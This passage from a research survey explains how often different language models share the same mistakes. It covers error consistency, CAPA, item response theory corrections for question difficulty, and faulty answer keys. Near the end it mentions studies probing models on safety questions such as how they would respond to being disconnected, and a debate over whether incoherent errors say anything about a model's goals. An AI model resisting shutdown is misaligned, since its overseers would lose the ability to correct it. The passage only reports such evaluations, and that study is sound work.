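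In a third dataset, which has no answer options, twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. Two models of average quality from different companies had errors with a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was again highest when both models tracked the human ratings well. Some of this correlation will come from the human raters, because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. If the person rated a résumé too harshly, every model appears to overrate it.

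### From error consistency to CAPA

The right-or-wrong measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 is called error consistency, and it covers what agreement when both wrong leaves out. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and err independently, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of questions:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Write c_obs for the share actually observed. Error consistency is then

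κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Error consistency (κ) is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, instead of the 82% expected by chance, their error consistency is 9/18, or 0.5. When two models have the same accuracy, κ equals the ordinary correlation between their errors. When their accuracies differ, κ is closer to zero than that correlation.

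Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and to sixteen standard convolutional neural networks, a common design for recognizing images. Both groups sorted the same pictures into 16 categories, such as dog or chair. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. A standard network called ResNet-50 scored only 0.068 with people, but 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network modeled on the primate visual system. The highest value, 0.793, was between two networks that differed in depth and wiring. Geirhos and colleagues warned that ensembles of such networks might gain less than hoped. All the networks had trained on one photo collection, ImageNet, so their similarity is weak evidence about models that learned from different data.

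Goel and colleagues built CAPA by replacing both quantities in the formula. Observed agreement becomes the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, this is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all options o, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to that option. Averaging over questions gives c_obs. For the expected agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let n be the number of options:

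c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

The last factor is the chance that two independent models, both wrong, choose the same one of the n − 1 wrong options. CAPA is again (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp). If a company doesn't publish its model's probabilities, one can set the probability of the chosen answer to 1 and the rest to 0.

The next table compares two models in each scenario of the four-question example from the beginning, in which every model got three questions right. Each model puts all its probability on its chosen answer.

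| Measure | Errors on different questions | Same question, different wrong answers | Same question, same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement when both wrong | undefined | 0 | 1 |
| CAPA | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Error consistency doesn't distinguish the last two columns, which was Goel's objection to it. Agreement when both wrong is undefined if the models never fail together, and it would be 1 in the last column whether they shared one error in four questions or one in a thousand. CAPA separates all three cases, but it combines how often models fail together with whether they then choose the same answer. It is positive in the middle column because the models agree on 75% of the questions, compared with the 58% expected by chance.

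Goel and colleagues also give an example with probabilities. Two models answer two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the other gives it 70% and 60%. The first option is correct only on the first question, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong, and their error consistency is 1. The chance that their sampled answers match is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, which averages 0.61. Each model gives the correct option 55% on average, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.105/0.495, or 0.21.

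CAPA uses the probabilities that models assign to answers, so it is sensitive to confidence as well as to shared mistakes. For example, two exact copies of a model make all the same mistakes, but if the model is right half the time on two-option questions and always assigns 60% probability to its preferred answer, their CAPA is only 0.04. If it assigned 99% instead, their CAPA would be 0.96. CAPA can therefore rise just because models become more confident, so any trend in it needs to be checked with a measure that uses only the chosen answers.

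### The trend with capability

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether better models share more mistakes. They took 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, ranging from Pythia with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to models with 70 billion or more. They tested the models on 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects, and 23 multiple-choice tasks from Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with the models from other developers in its band. They left out pairs from the same developer because companies often train one model on another's answers or continue training an older model, which can make the models' mistakes similar regardless of accuracy.

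CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It also rose within each of the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and within most of the Big Bench Hard tasks, though the task results are noisy because each task has at most 250 questions. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they used only the chosen answers and when they used error consistency, so models' growing confidence can't be the whole explanation. They did not find it with Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two models' full sets of probabilities without correcting for accuracy. Two unsure models are similar on this measure because both spread their probability thinly, whichever answers they would choose, so the lack of a trend there is not strong evidence against one.

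The inclusion of very weak models is a more serious limit. A model as small as the weakest Pythia can probably do little more than guess on MMLU-Pro, and models that guess share mistakes only by chance. Some of the trend may therefore reflect models moving from guessing to consistently choosing particular answers, some of them wrong, rather than convergence among models that are already good. The weaker gradient in Kim's Hugging Face data, which excludes the least accurate models, fits this explanation, but the steep gradient on Helm does not.

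The two 2025 papers also don't confirm each other fully independently. Much of their evidence comes from one leaderboard, and Helm's questions come from MMLU, the older benchmark on which MMLU-Pro is based. Goel and colleagues judged question difficulty a minor cause of the overlap after preliminary tests, but later researchers dispute how much of it difficulty explains.

### Forecasts, estimates and research problems

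A tempting wrong option on a multiple-choice question may draw different models to the same mistake, but forecasting questions that ask for a probability have no such options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events. The questions came from the forecasting website Metaculus, and all their outcomes were known by the end of 2025. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, ranging from 0.74 for Claude and Gemini to 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

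The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three were right and extremely confident. The average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier work by Mannes, Soll and Larrick.

The comparison with people is much weaker than it looks, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing, and each tosses a coin on every question to choose between 40% and 60%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but both errors are negative whenever the event happens and positive whenever it doesn't. If half the events happen, the correlation between their errors is 0.96. Good forecasters will tend to have a lower correlation, because their forecasts follow the outcomes more closely. The people on Metaculus were good forecasters,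 with a combined Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. A fair baseline would need individual people's forecasts on these same questions, which Spiro did not have. Even without that baseline, some shared error is clear, because all three models leaned toward expecting too many events to happen.

Spiro also tested whether human forecasts had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onward. The community's forecasts had shifted slightly toward what the models would later predict (correlation 0.20). But both people and models tend to move toward the truth, and when Spiro controlled for the actual outcome, the remaining shift toward the models was small and not statistically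 distinguishable from zero.

The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out a modest influence. Its timing also made detection harder, because it allowed people only about two months to adopt ChatGPT and measured influence with forecasts from models that didn't exist at the time. Metaculus forecasters also have little reason to copy the models, because they are experienced and more accurate.

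A further comparison went against the idea that people were picking up the models' biases. Spiro averaged the errors within each of five subjects, such as technology and health, to get what the paper calls a bias fingerprint. The correlation between the human and model fingerprints was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterward. Spiro concludes that models inherited human biases from their training text. That may be so, but each correlation is based on only five data points, the later period has just 60 questions, and in a permutation test the change could easily be chance. The problem of the common outcome also applies here, because in a subject where few of the predicted events happened, people and models will both seem to have overestimated how likely the events were.

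Numerical estimates give firmer evidence of shared error outside multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. It averaged each model's error on a question over repeated answers and found an average correlation of 0.83 between models. A few questions with enormous answers inflated that figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. Here too, both models' errors are measured against the same true value, so models that underestimate all large quantities would appear to share many separate mistakes. But the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after the general trend with size was removed. The small models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than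 models from different families.

Results on scientific research questions are more ambiguous. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) built SDE, a benchmark of 1,125 questions from 43 kinds of research task, such as planning how to make a molecule. They compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found correlations above 0.8 between every pair of models in chemistry and physics.

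These are correlations between the models' accuracies on each kind of task, of which chemistry has 12 and physics 7. They show that the models tend to do badly on the same kinds of task, but accuracies can correlate this way even when the models miss different questions. Song and colleagues do report that all four models missed the same 4 of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. That is far more than chance would explain. If each model independently missed 30% of the questions, all four would miss the same question less than 1% of the time. But this was a single kind of task, chosen as an illustration, and the plotted results record only whether each answer was right, not whether the wrong answers matched.

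Song and colleagues collected 86 of the questions that the leading models most often missed. Most models did very badly on this set, as expected, because it was chosen from those models' failures. GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive model that can spend longer on each problem, correctly answered nine questions that every other model missed. It had some advantage because it was not one of the four models in the overlap comparison, but the result shows that later models need not share a failure common to the leading models of an earlier time.

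### Current models and untested tasks

Chen provides the most recent broad measurements. The core of the work, done in mid-2026, covered 15 models from nine companies or model families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and cheaper models. The average error correlation was 0.46 on a mix of four mostly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Shared error is therefore not limited to the older models in the 2025 surveys. The results don't establish whether it has grown since then, because Chen used different questions and a different measure, and error correlation depends on accuracy.

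Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap only a little. The table shows Chen's results alongside those of two other studies. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open models to estimate whether the models took factual claims to be true. Hossain and colleagues asked leading models to pick the better of two answers on the RewardBench benchmark.

| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
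|---|---|---|
| Chen, four mostly easy benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, factual claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues, better of two answers | 0.40 (Gemini models only) | 0.42 |

The largest reduction is 0.10, and the last row shows none. Levels cannot be compared across rows because the tasks and accuracies differ, but in every row most of the correlation remains when the models come from different families.

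No survey published by late 2026 appears to measure how often current frontier models fail on the same agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools to reach a goal. The 2026 repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment used coding agents, but only on a single task. Chen also tested models on writing code, which is closer to real work than exam questions but still isn't a long task with tools. On safety, the nearest result comes from Hossain's experiment, in which six leading models judged pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and their errors had a correlation of 0.41. Judging answers is a different skill from behaving safely, so this result doesn't show whether the same request would lead several models to give dangerous help.

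Measuring overlap in agentic work would also require a new definition of a shared mistake, because there is no list of answer options to compare. Two agents might fail at different steps because of the same misunderstanding, or at the same step for unrelated reasons.

### Association and cause

The surveys compare different models at one point in time. In both Kim's and Goel's data, the more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes, but they are also often larger and newer than the weaker ones. Their developers may also have trained them on more of the same text or tuned them with similar examples. Kim's regression on the Hugging Face data controls for company, architecture and size, but it can't control for training data, which few developers disclose in enough detail.

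This kind of association therefore can't show that improving a particular model would make its mistakes more like those of other models. To test that directly, researchers would have to follow the same models through training, or change one factor at a time and measure the overlap again. The surveys are also weak evidence about change over time. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging, but in the Hugging Face data, with accuracy and the other characteristics held fixed, a one-standard-deviation difference in one model's generation was associated with only 0.3 percentage points more agreement.

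## How much of the overlap comes from hard questions and faulty grading

Two models can both be marked wrong on a question because they share a quirk, because the question is hard for every model, or because the answer key is wrong. The 2025 surveys compared models with independent ones of the same accuracy, which assumes that all questions are equally hard and all answer keys are correct. Eckhardt and Lee had shown long before that uneven difficulty alone makes separately written programs fail together. In 2026 researchers began to debate how much of the overlap between language models comes from uneven difficulty. In one large study, the questions that every model seemed to get wrong turned out to have been graded incorrectly.

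### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses one set of answers to estimate both how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. Each test-taker has an ability, θ. Each question has a number d for how easy it is, and a number a, called its discrimination, for how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, treat language models as the test-takers and give the chance of a correct answer as

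Φ(a × θ + d)

Φ is again the share of the bell curve below a given value. The table shows the predicted chances for two questions with a discrimination of 1.

| Question | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = 1) | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Hard (d = −1) | 2% | 16% | 50% |

A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties from the full record of right and wrong answers, adjusting all the numbers together until the predicted chances fit the record as well as possible. A question that most models miss gets a low d, and a model that succeeds where most others fail gets a high θ.

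A residual is the part of a result that the prediction leaves unexplained. It equals the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, minus the predicted chance of a right answer. If the strong model misses the easy question, its residual is −0.98. On the hard question, its residual is either +0.5 or −0.5. When two equally strong models answer many questions this hard and err independently, their residuals have the same sign half the time, and the correlation between the residuals is zero. If the models tend to miss the same questions, the correlation is positive, and neither ability nor difficulty explains it. Jo and colleagues use this correlation to measure excess agreement.

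Adjusting for difficulty can greatly reduce the measured correlation. In the earlier example of programs that fail only on the harder half of their inputs, uneven difficulty alone produced a correlation of 0.25. After adjusting for the correct difficulty of each half, the residual correlation is zero.

### The leaderboards with difficulty included

Jo and colleagues fitted this model to the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, Helm (72 models) and Hugging Face (451 models). Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. Jo and colleagues compared four null models: Kim's baseline, Goel's baseline, an item response model in which every question is equally hard, and the full model, in which each question has its own difficulty.

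The AI models looked clearly correlated under the three null models that ignored question difficulty. Under the full null model, which accounted for difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. A finding that had seemed solid in two separate surveys therefore depended heavily on what was assumed about question difficulty.

The slightly negative values can come from the fit itself, so they don't mean that models avoid each other's mistakes. When the fit gives each question its own difficulty, the residuals on a question add up to roughly zero across the models, so if some models did better than predicted, others must have done worse. For N models, this alone pulls the average correlation down to about −1/(N − 1), which is −0.01 for the 72 models on Helm and −0.11 for a pool of ten.

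In the main analysis, an "item" was a single answer option. A model succeeded on an option by choosing it if it was right or leaving it alone if it was wrong. The fit could therefore capture how tempting a particular wrong option was, so models' agreement on that option counted as expected. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passage they referred to, and asked GPT-4o each one 1,200 times. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still had strong preferences when Bradley removed the question too and left only the options. If many models share a preference like that, an option-level null model attributes their agreement to difficulty, which is a problem if the purpose is to measure shared quirks. Jo and colleagues got similar results when they treated whole questions as the items, so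 the drop in correlation doesn't come only from tempting options.

### How similar models hide their similarity

The difficulties are estimated from the models' own answers, which creates a problem that Jo and colleagues examined in a second experiment. If the pool consists of twenty identical copies of a model that always gives the same answers, every question is either right for all twenty or wrong for all twenty. Under the fit, some questions are then trivially easy and the rest impossible. Its predictions are perfect and no residual correlation remains, so the copies appear to share nothing beyond the difficulty of the test. If other models join the pool and answer some of the "impossible" questions correctly, the estimated difficulty of those questions falls, and the copies' joint failures on them show up as residual correlation.

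Jo and colleagues found something similar on Helm. When they fitted the statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them looked like noise, although models from one company probably share designs and training data. As they added other companies' models, the estimated correlations among the OpenAI models rose.

They repeated the test with 57 models they had trained to predict from census-style data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, and the others were two logistic regressions and 15 small neural networks. The random forests seemed uncorrelated when analyzed alone. Their similarity appeared only when the pool also included the other models and 25 artificial "models" whose successes were random and independent. Excess agreement is therefore hardest to detect when all the models in a pool share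 it.

The models in the Helm results may err independently once we account for question difficulty, or they may be so similar that their shared weaknesses make some questions look inherently hard. Jo and colleagues say we can't tell which explanation is right from the correlations alone.

### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of agreement, some null model will explain it. Three models, for example, can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers on a question, so the null model can divide questions into eight types, each certain to produce one pattern. The models are then trivially independent given the type, because the type determines every result. If all three fail on 5% of questions, this null model treats those questions as impossible for them. The same construction works for any number of models, m, with at most 2ᵐ types.

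Real analyses don't go that far, but they can move in that direction by giving each AI model several abilities instead of one, such as one for mathematics and another for reading. Jo and colleagues fitted versions with up to 64 abilities, and the residual correlations on both leaderboards approached zero as the number grew. A residual correlation of zero is therefore informative only if the null model was restrictive enough that it could have left some correlation unexplained.

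A further theorem shows that variety in the data provides some protection by limiting how far the estimated abilities and difficulties can stray while still fitting almost equally well. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of a measure of how varied the models and questions are, so quadrupling that measure halves the limit.

To choose between the two readings, Jo and colleagues fitted a version with two abilities and plotted each model's position. On Helm, the models lay along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. One ability therefore describes them well, but they may not be independent, because models with similar training could produce the same pattern. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy or with strength in particular subjects. The clusters matched the models' contributors, families and development methods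 more closely.

A null model with two abilities would account for those clusters without monoculture, even though common origins are one of the things a study of monoculture looks for. Jo and colleagues reject it for that reason and conclude that Hugging Face contains some monoculture. Their reasoning is sound, but it mainly concerns related models in a pool of mostly open ones, so it is weaker evidence on whether leading models from rival companies share mistakes.

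Their guidelines ask researchers to choose a varied pool and to decide, before fitting anything, which kinds of agreement the null model may explain. For example, they need to decide whether agreement due to a shared architecture counts as expected or as part of the problem. The guidelines then ask them to try every reasonable null model and, if the conclusions differ, look for a structure they can interpret.

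### A second reanalysis and a fresh panel

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), published by the research and newsletter site Future Shock, reached a similar result with a larger set of questions. It used existing records covering 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between models was 0.498. After adjusting for each question's difficulty and discrimination, the median residual correlation was −0.018.

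The drop is less precise than it looks because CAPA and residual correlation are different measures, so subtracting one from the other means little. Many pairs could also be strongly correlated even though the median is near zero. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs, about 4%, had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, and those pairs may not be typical. Jo's second experiment also applies here, because the question difficulties came from the models' answers.

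Zinner then gave 1,500 new questions to ten endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, and all ten answered every question. After the adjustment, models from different families still had a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093). This is better evidence than the median from old records, and it suggests that difficulty explains most, but not all, of the overlap. The true figure could be higher, because ten models produce few disagreements for estimating what is hard in general.

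The two reanalyses seem to conflict on whether models from the same family share errors. Zinner grouped models by their failures and compared the groups with the developers' names, using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The index was 0.012 for 127 models in the old records and −0.071 in the new panel. But Jo and colleagues found clusters that followed the models' origins, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed several points more often. The conflict may arise partly because a developer's name is a poor guide to a model's ancestry, since many developers retrain another company's model. A few points of extra agreement between related models can also be too little to affect the grouping.

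Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get all right or all wrong together, as would be expected if the questions required the same piece of knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the content, and it came mostly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali removed the effect of guesses, the remaining pattern was barely significant and seemed to come from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

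### Difficulty as the models experience it

An item response model rates a question as hard when the AI models in the pool tend to miss it. Most models failed the car-wash riddle, so an item response model would rate it as very hard and treat the matching failures as expected, even though the answer is obvious to anyone who remembers that the car has to be at the car wash. The same data can be described as difficulty or as a shared blind spot.

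The questions people consider hard are often not the ones models get wrong most. *RIDE* (2025) compared the error rates of 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions with human-assigned difficulty levels, and found a rank correlation of only 0.34. Difficulty also changes with wording. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), models answered the same questions in several languages, and the correlation between difficulty rankings averaged about 0.5 across pairs of languages. If the difficulty lay entirely in the mathematics or the facts, translation should have changed the rankings much less. Noise in the estimates or flaws in the translations could explain some of the difference, but these results make it risky to treat estimated difficulty as a fixed property of a question.

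Shared errors hurt a majority vote equally whether they are attributed to hard questions or to similarity between the models. In the shared-factor model, an analysis that estimated the hidden value U perfectly would find a residual correlation of zero, but even an unlimited number of voters would still be wrong on every question that most voters miss. A low residual correlation does show that there is little to gain from searching for a particular model to add to the group, because other models of the same accuracy would find the same questions hard.

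### Questions that seemed to defeat every model

In June 2026, Chen reported that no model in a pool of up to 67, from 21 providers, answered certain questions correctly. These questions made up 5.2% of MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics problems), 7.9% of a set of programming problems, and 12.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions asked without answer options. When the options were restored, each science question was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen concluded that open-ended tasks reveal shared failures that multiple choice hides.

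Most of this was wrong, and in September 2026 Chen published corrected figures in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*. An audit had traced 16 of the 17 mathematics cases to reference answers such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", which the grading program could not match to any response. The other case involved an answer that was cut off.

| Test | All-wrong questions, June | All-wrong questions after the audit |
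|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| Science questions without options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answer | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Even the one remaining question is doubtful, because raters judged it ambiguous. Some programming problems accept several different correct outputs, and once the grading allowed for that, every problem was solved by at least one model. For the science questions, Chen first removed those that make no sense without their answer options, such as "Which of the following is true?" Each of the remaining 54 was answered correctly by at least one model. Five LLM judges graded the answers, and this result depends somewhat on their grading. If an answer counted as correct only when all five accepted it, 4 of the 54 questions were missed by every model.

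The best model's score of only 83.6% on MATH-500 in the June results was a warning sign, because three models had already reached about 96% by January on Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a public leaderboard. After the audit, Chen's best model scored 98.8%. The correction raised the ceiling for an ensemble from 94.8% to 100%, but reduced its largest possible gain over the best single model from 11.2 percentage points to 1.2.

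The grading mistake also explains why all 67 models seemed to fail together about 2.5 times as often as the shared-factor model predicted. Chen took this as a sign of a common shock, and in a sense it was, because a reference answer that no response can match causes every model to be marked wrong. As the pool grows, genuine joint failures become rarer but those caused by grading do not, so the gap between observed and predicted joint failures widens. Chen's average correlations of 0.53 and 0.78 for the mathematics benchmark come from the same June grading and are probably also too high.

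The corrected counts of zero don't rule out a true all-wrong rate of up to about 1% for the 330 questions, or about 5% for the 54. The size of the pool is a bigger limitation, because a single correct answer among 67 models, perhaps a lucky one from a cheap model, keeps a question off the all-wrong list. Three or five of those models could still miss many of the same questions, and few real ensembles have more members than that.

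### Wrong keys and cut-off answers elsewhere

Bradley had found a similar problem two years earlier, using published answers from 37 models to the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro. All 37 missed the same 160 questions. Across these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option was spread fairly evenly between about 23%, the share expected from random guessing, and 100%.

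On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. For six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so the models agreed because the test was flawed. This explanation can't be extended to all shared errors, because Bradley says the marked answer is the only correct one in most cases, and all 666 pairs of models chose matching wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict. Near-unanimous agreement against the key is a good reason to check it, and is much stronger evidence of a flaw than ordinary overlap.

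Item response theory can help identify faulty questions. The method in *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) assumes that a test measures a single ability and flags questions whose statistics fall outside the range this allows. For example, a question that strong models miss more often than weak ones would be suspicious. Across nine benchmarks, expert reviewers found flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work puts the share of flawed questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, at up to 5%. After reviewers fixed the flaws, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K.

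An answer key that no response can match is harder to catch this way. Every model fails the question, so it looks like a very hard one, and an adjustment for difficulty will treat the error as difficulty. In the audit, Chen found the faults by reading the questions.

Answers cut off by a test's output limit create another kind of false overlap. Models that reason at length sometimes reach the limit before they give an answer, and a long problem will push several models over it. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examined 45 attempts by three reasoning models at 15 competition problems. Eight of the 11 errors were sound approaches that reached the output limit before they were finished. In two others, models independently reached the same wrong answer through the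 same invalid step. Majority voting corrected none of the 11.

With so few errors, the proportions are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 48% to 91% for the share due to truncation and 2% to 52% for the share due to shared wrong steps. A higher output limit might have fixed most of the truncated attempts, but it would not correct a reasoning mistake that two models share.

### Whether stronger models still err more alike

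Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty could explain their finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They ranked questions by the share of models that answered correctly, divided them into bands and calculated the average CAPA for each band. This average was nearly the same in every band and rose only slightly for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the trend.

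Goel and colleagues' check can't show whether CAPA still rises with capability among equally hard questions, because they averaged over weak and strong models within each band of difficulty.

Question difficulty can make errors more correlated among stronger models, just as debugging can make software failures coincide. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and all models err independently on any given question. Weak models miss 60% of the easy half and 80% of the hard half, while strong models miss 5% and 55%. The correlation between errors is then 0.05 for two weak models and 0.30 for two strong ones. It is higher for the strong models because they have eliminated most of their mistakes on easy questions, not because they share more quirks.

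Faulty grading has a similar effect. In the next table, the grading marks every answer to 2% of the questions as wrong, and the models err independently on the rest.

| True error rate of each model | Measured error correlation | Share of joint failures due to faulty grading |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.04 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 67% |
| 2% | 0.49 | 98% |

As models improve, faulty grading accounts for a larger share of their apparent errors. For nearly perfect models, it would account for almost all of the measured overlap. This effect can't explain much of the trend on Hugging Face, because the models there still made many real errors. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger ones, answered only 51% of a selection of MMLU-Pro questions correctly in Goel's tests. The effect may have been larger on Helm, whose questions are easier, and it is a serious concern for current models on any older benchmark.

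Uneven difficulty explains why strong models miss the same questions, but not why they choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models are also more likely to choose the same wrong option when they miss the same question. One possibility is that stronger models rule out the absurd options and are left with the same plausible wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would also contribute, because models that know the right answer will all be marked wrong for giving it.

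The trend in raw overlap is therefore well supported, and it matters to anyone who combines models' answers by voting. It is still unclear whether stronger models also share more errors than question difficulty would predict. To find out, researchers would have to compare residual correlations at different levels of capability, using a varied pool of models and questions whose answer keys have been checked. Jo and colleagues don't break their residuals down by capability.

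Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain all of the similarity between particular models. The near-identical pair on Helm, text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, answered the same questions as every other pair, so difficulty can't explain why those two matched so much more closely. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a weaker pattern of this kind across 38 models. They gave every model the same 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how well a compression program could use patterns shared by two models' replies, beyond what length and the mix of characters would predict.

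They then counted matching wrong answers on ten benchmarks. They estimated how often two models would match anyway from the wrong answers the other 36 models gave to the same question, so a wrong option that many models chose did not count as a special link between two of them. Pairs with less similar chat replies shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but the chats had nothing to do with the test questions.

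Numerical estimates are another sign that hard questions don't explain all of the overlap, because difficulty can explain why two models both make large errors but not why they err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of single answers from two different models. At that correlation, averaging one answer from each of 30 models would reduce error less than averaging two independent answers.

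## Repeated-run experiments on which errors averaging removes

Benchmark surveys usually use one answer per model and question, which isn't enough to tell a mistake the model would make every time from a chance error on a single run. To separate the two, researchers ask the same model the same question many times and average its answers. The bias is the distance from that average to the correct answer, and the variance is the scatter around the average. Doing this for several models shows whether they share a bias.

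### Measuring bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An answer to a multiple-choice question can be written as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. Its error is the squared distance from the list for the correct answer, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. If a model chooses the correct option in 60% of runs and the same wrong option in the other 40%, its average error is 0.8. Its average answer puts 0.6 on the correct option and 0.4 on the wrong one, so the error of the average answer is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. This is the squared bias, and the remaining 0.48 is variance.

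Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, in this case 60%. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all questions and divide by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every run, and a value of 1 means its average answer is always correct. On two-option questions, this value is the chance that a second run would be right when the first was wrong.

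Most of Hägele and colleagues' multiple-choice results use a related version. The model gives a probability for each option, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. The bias is the error of a geometric average of these probabilities. They found similar patterns with both versions.

A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that Hägele and colleagues switch between their technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning. Incoherence in the technical sense can rise even as a model's answers become more consistent. If a model is right half the time on a two-option question, its error-incoherence is 50% and two of its runs agree 50% of the time. If it is right 98% of the time, its error-incoherence is 98%, but two runs agree 96% of the time. This may be why Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation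 of Model Coherence*, found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend on the same raw data.

A critic described a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand, and doubted that its very high error-incoherence should reassure anyone about its goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, replied that this did seem a much better position to be in. Error-incoherence has a more practical use in combining answers, because it gives the share of the error that averaging enough runs would remove.

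### Where errors vary from run to run

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench, a test of coding agents in which each run produced a list of passed and failed checks, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, these attempts used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt.

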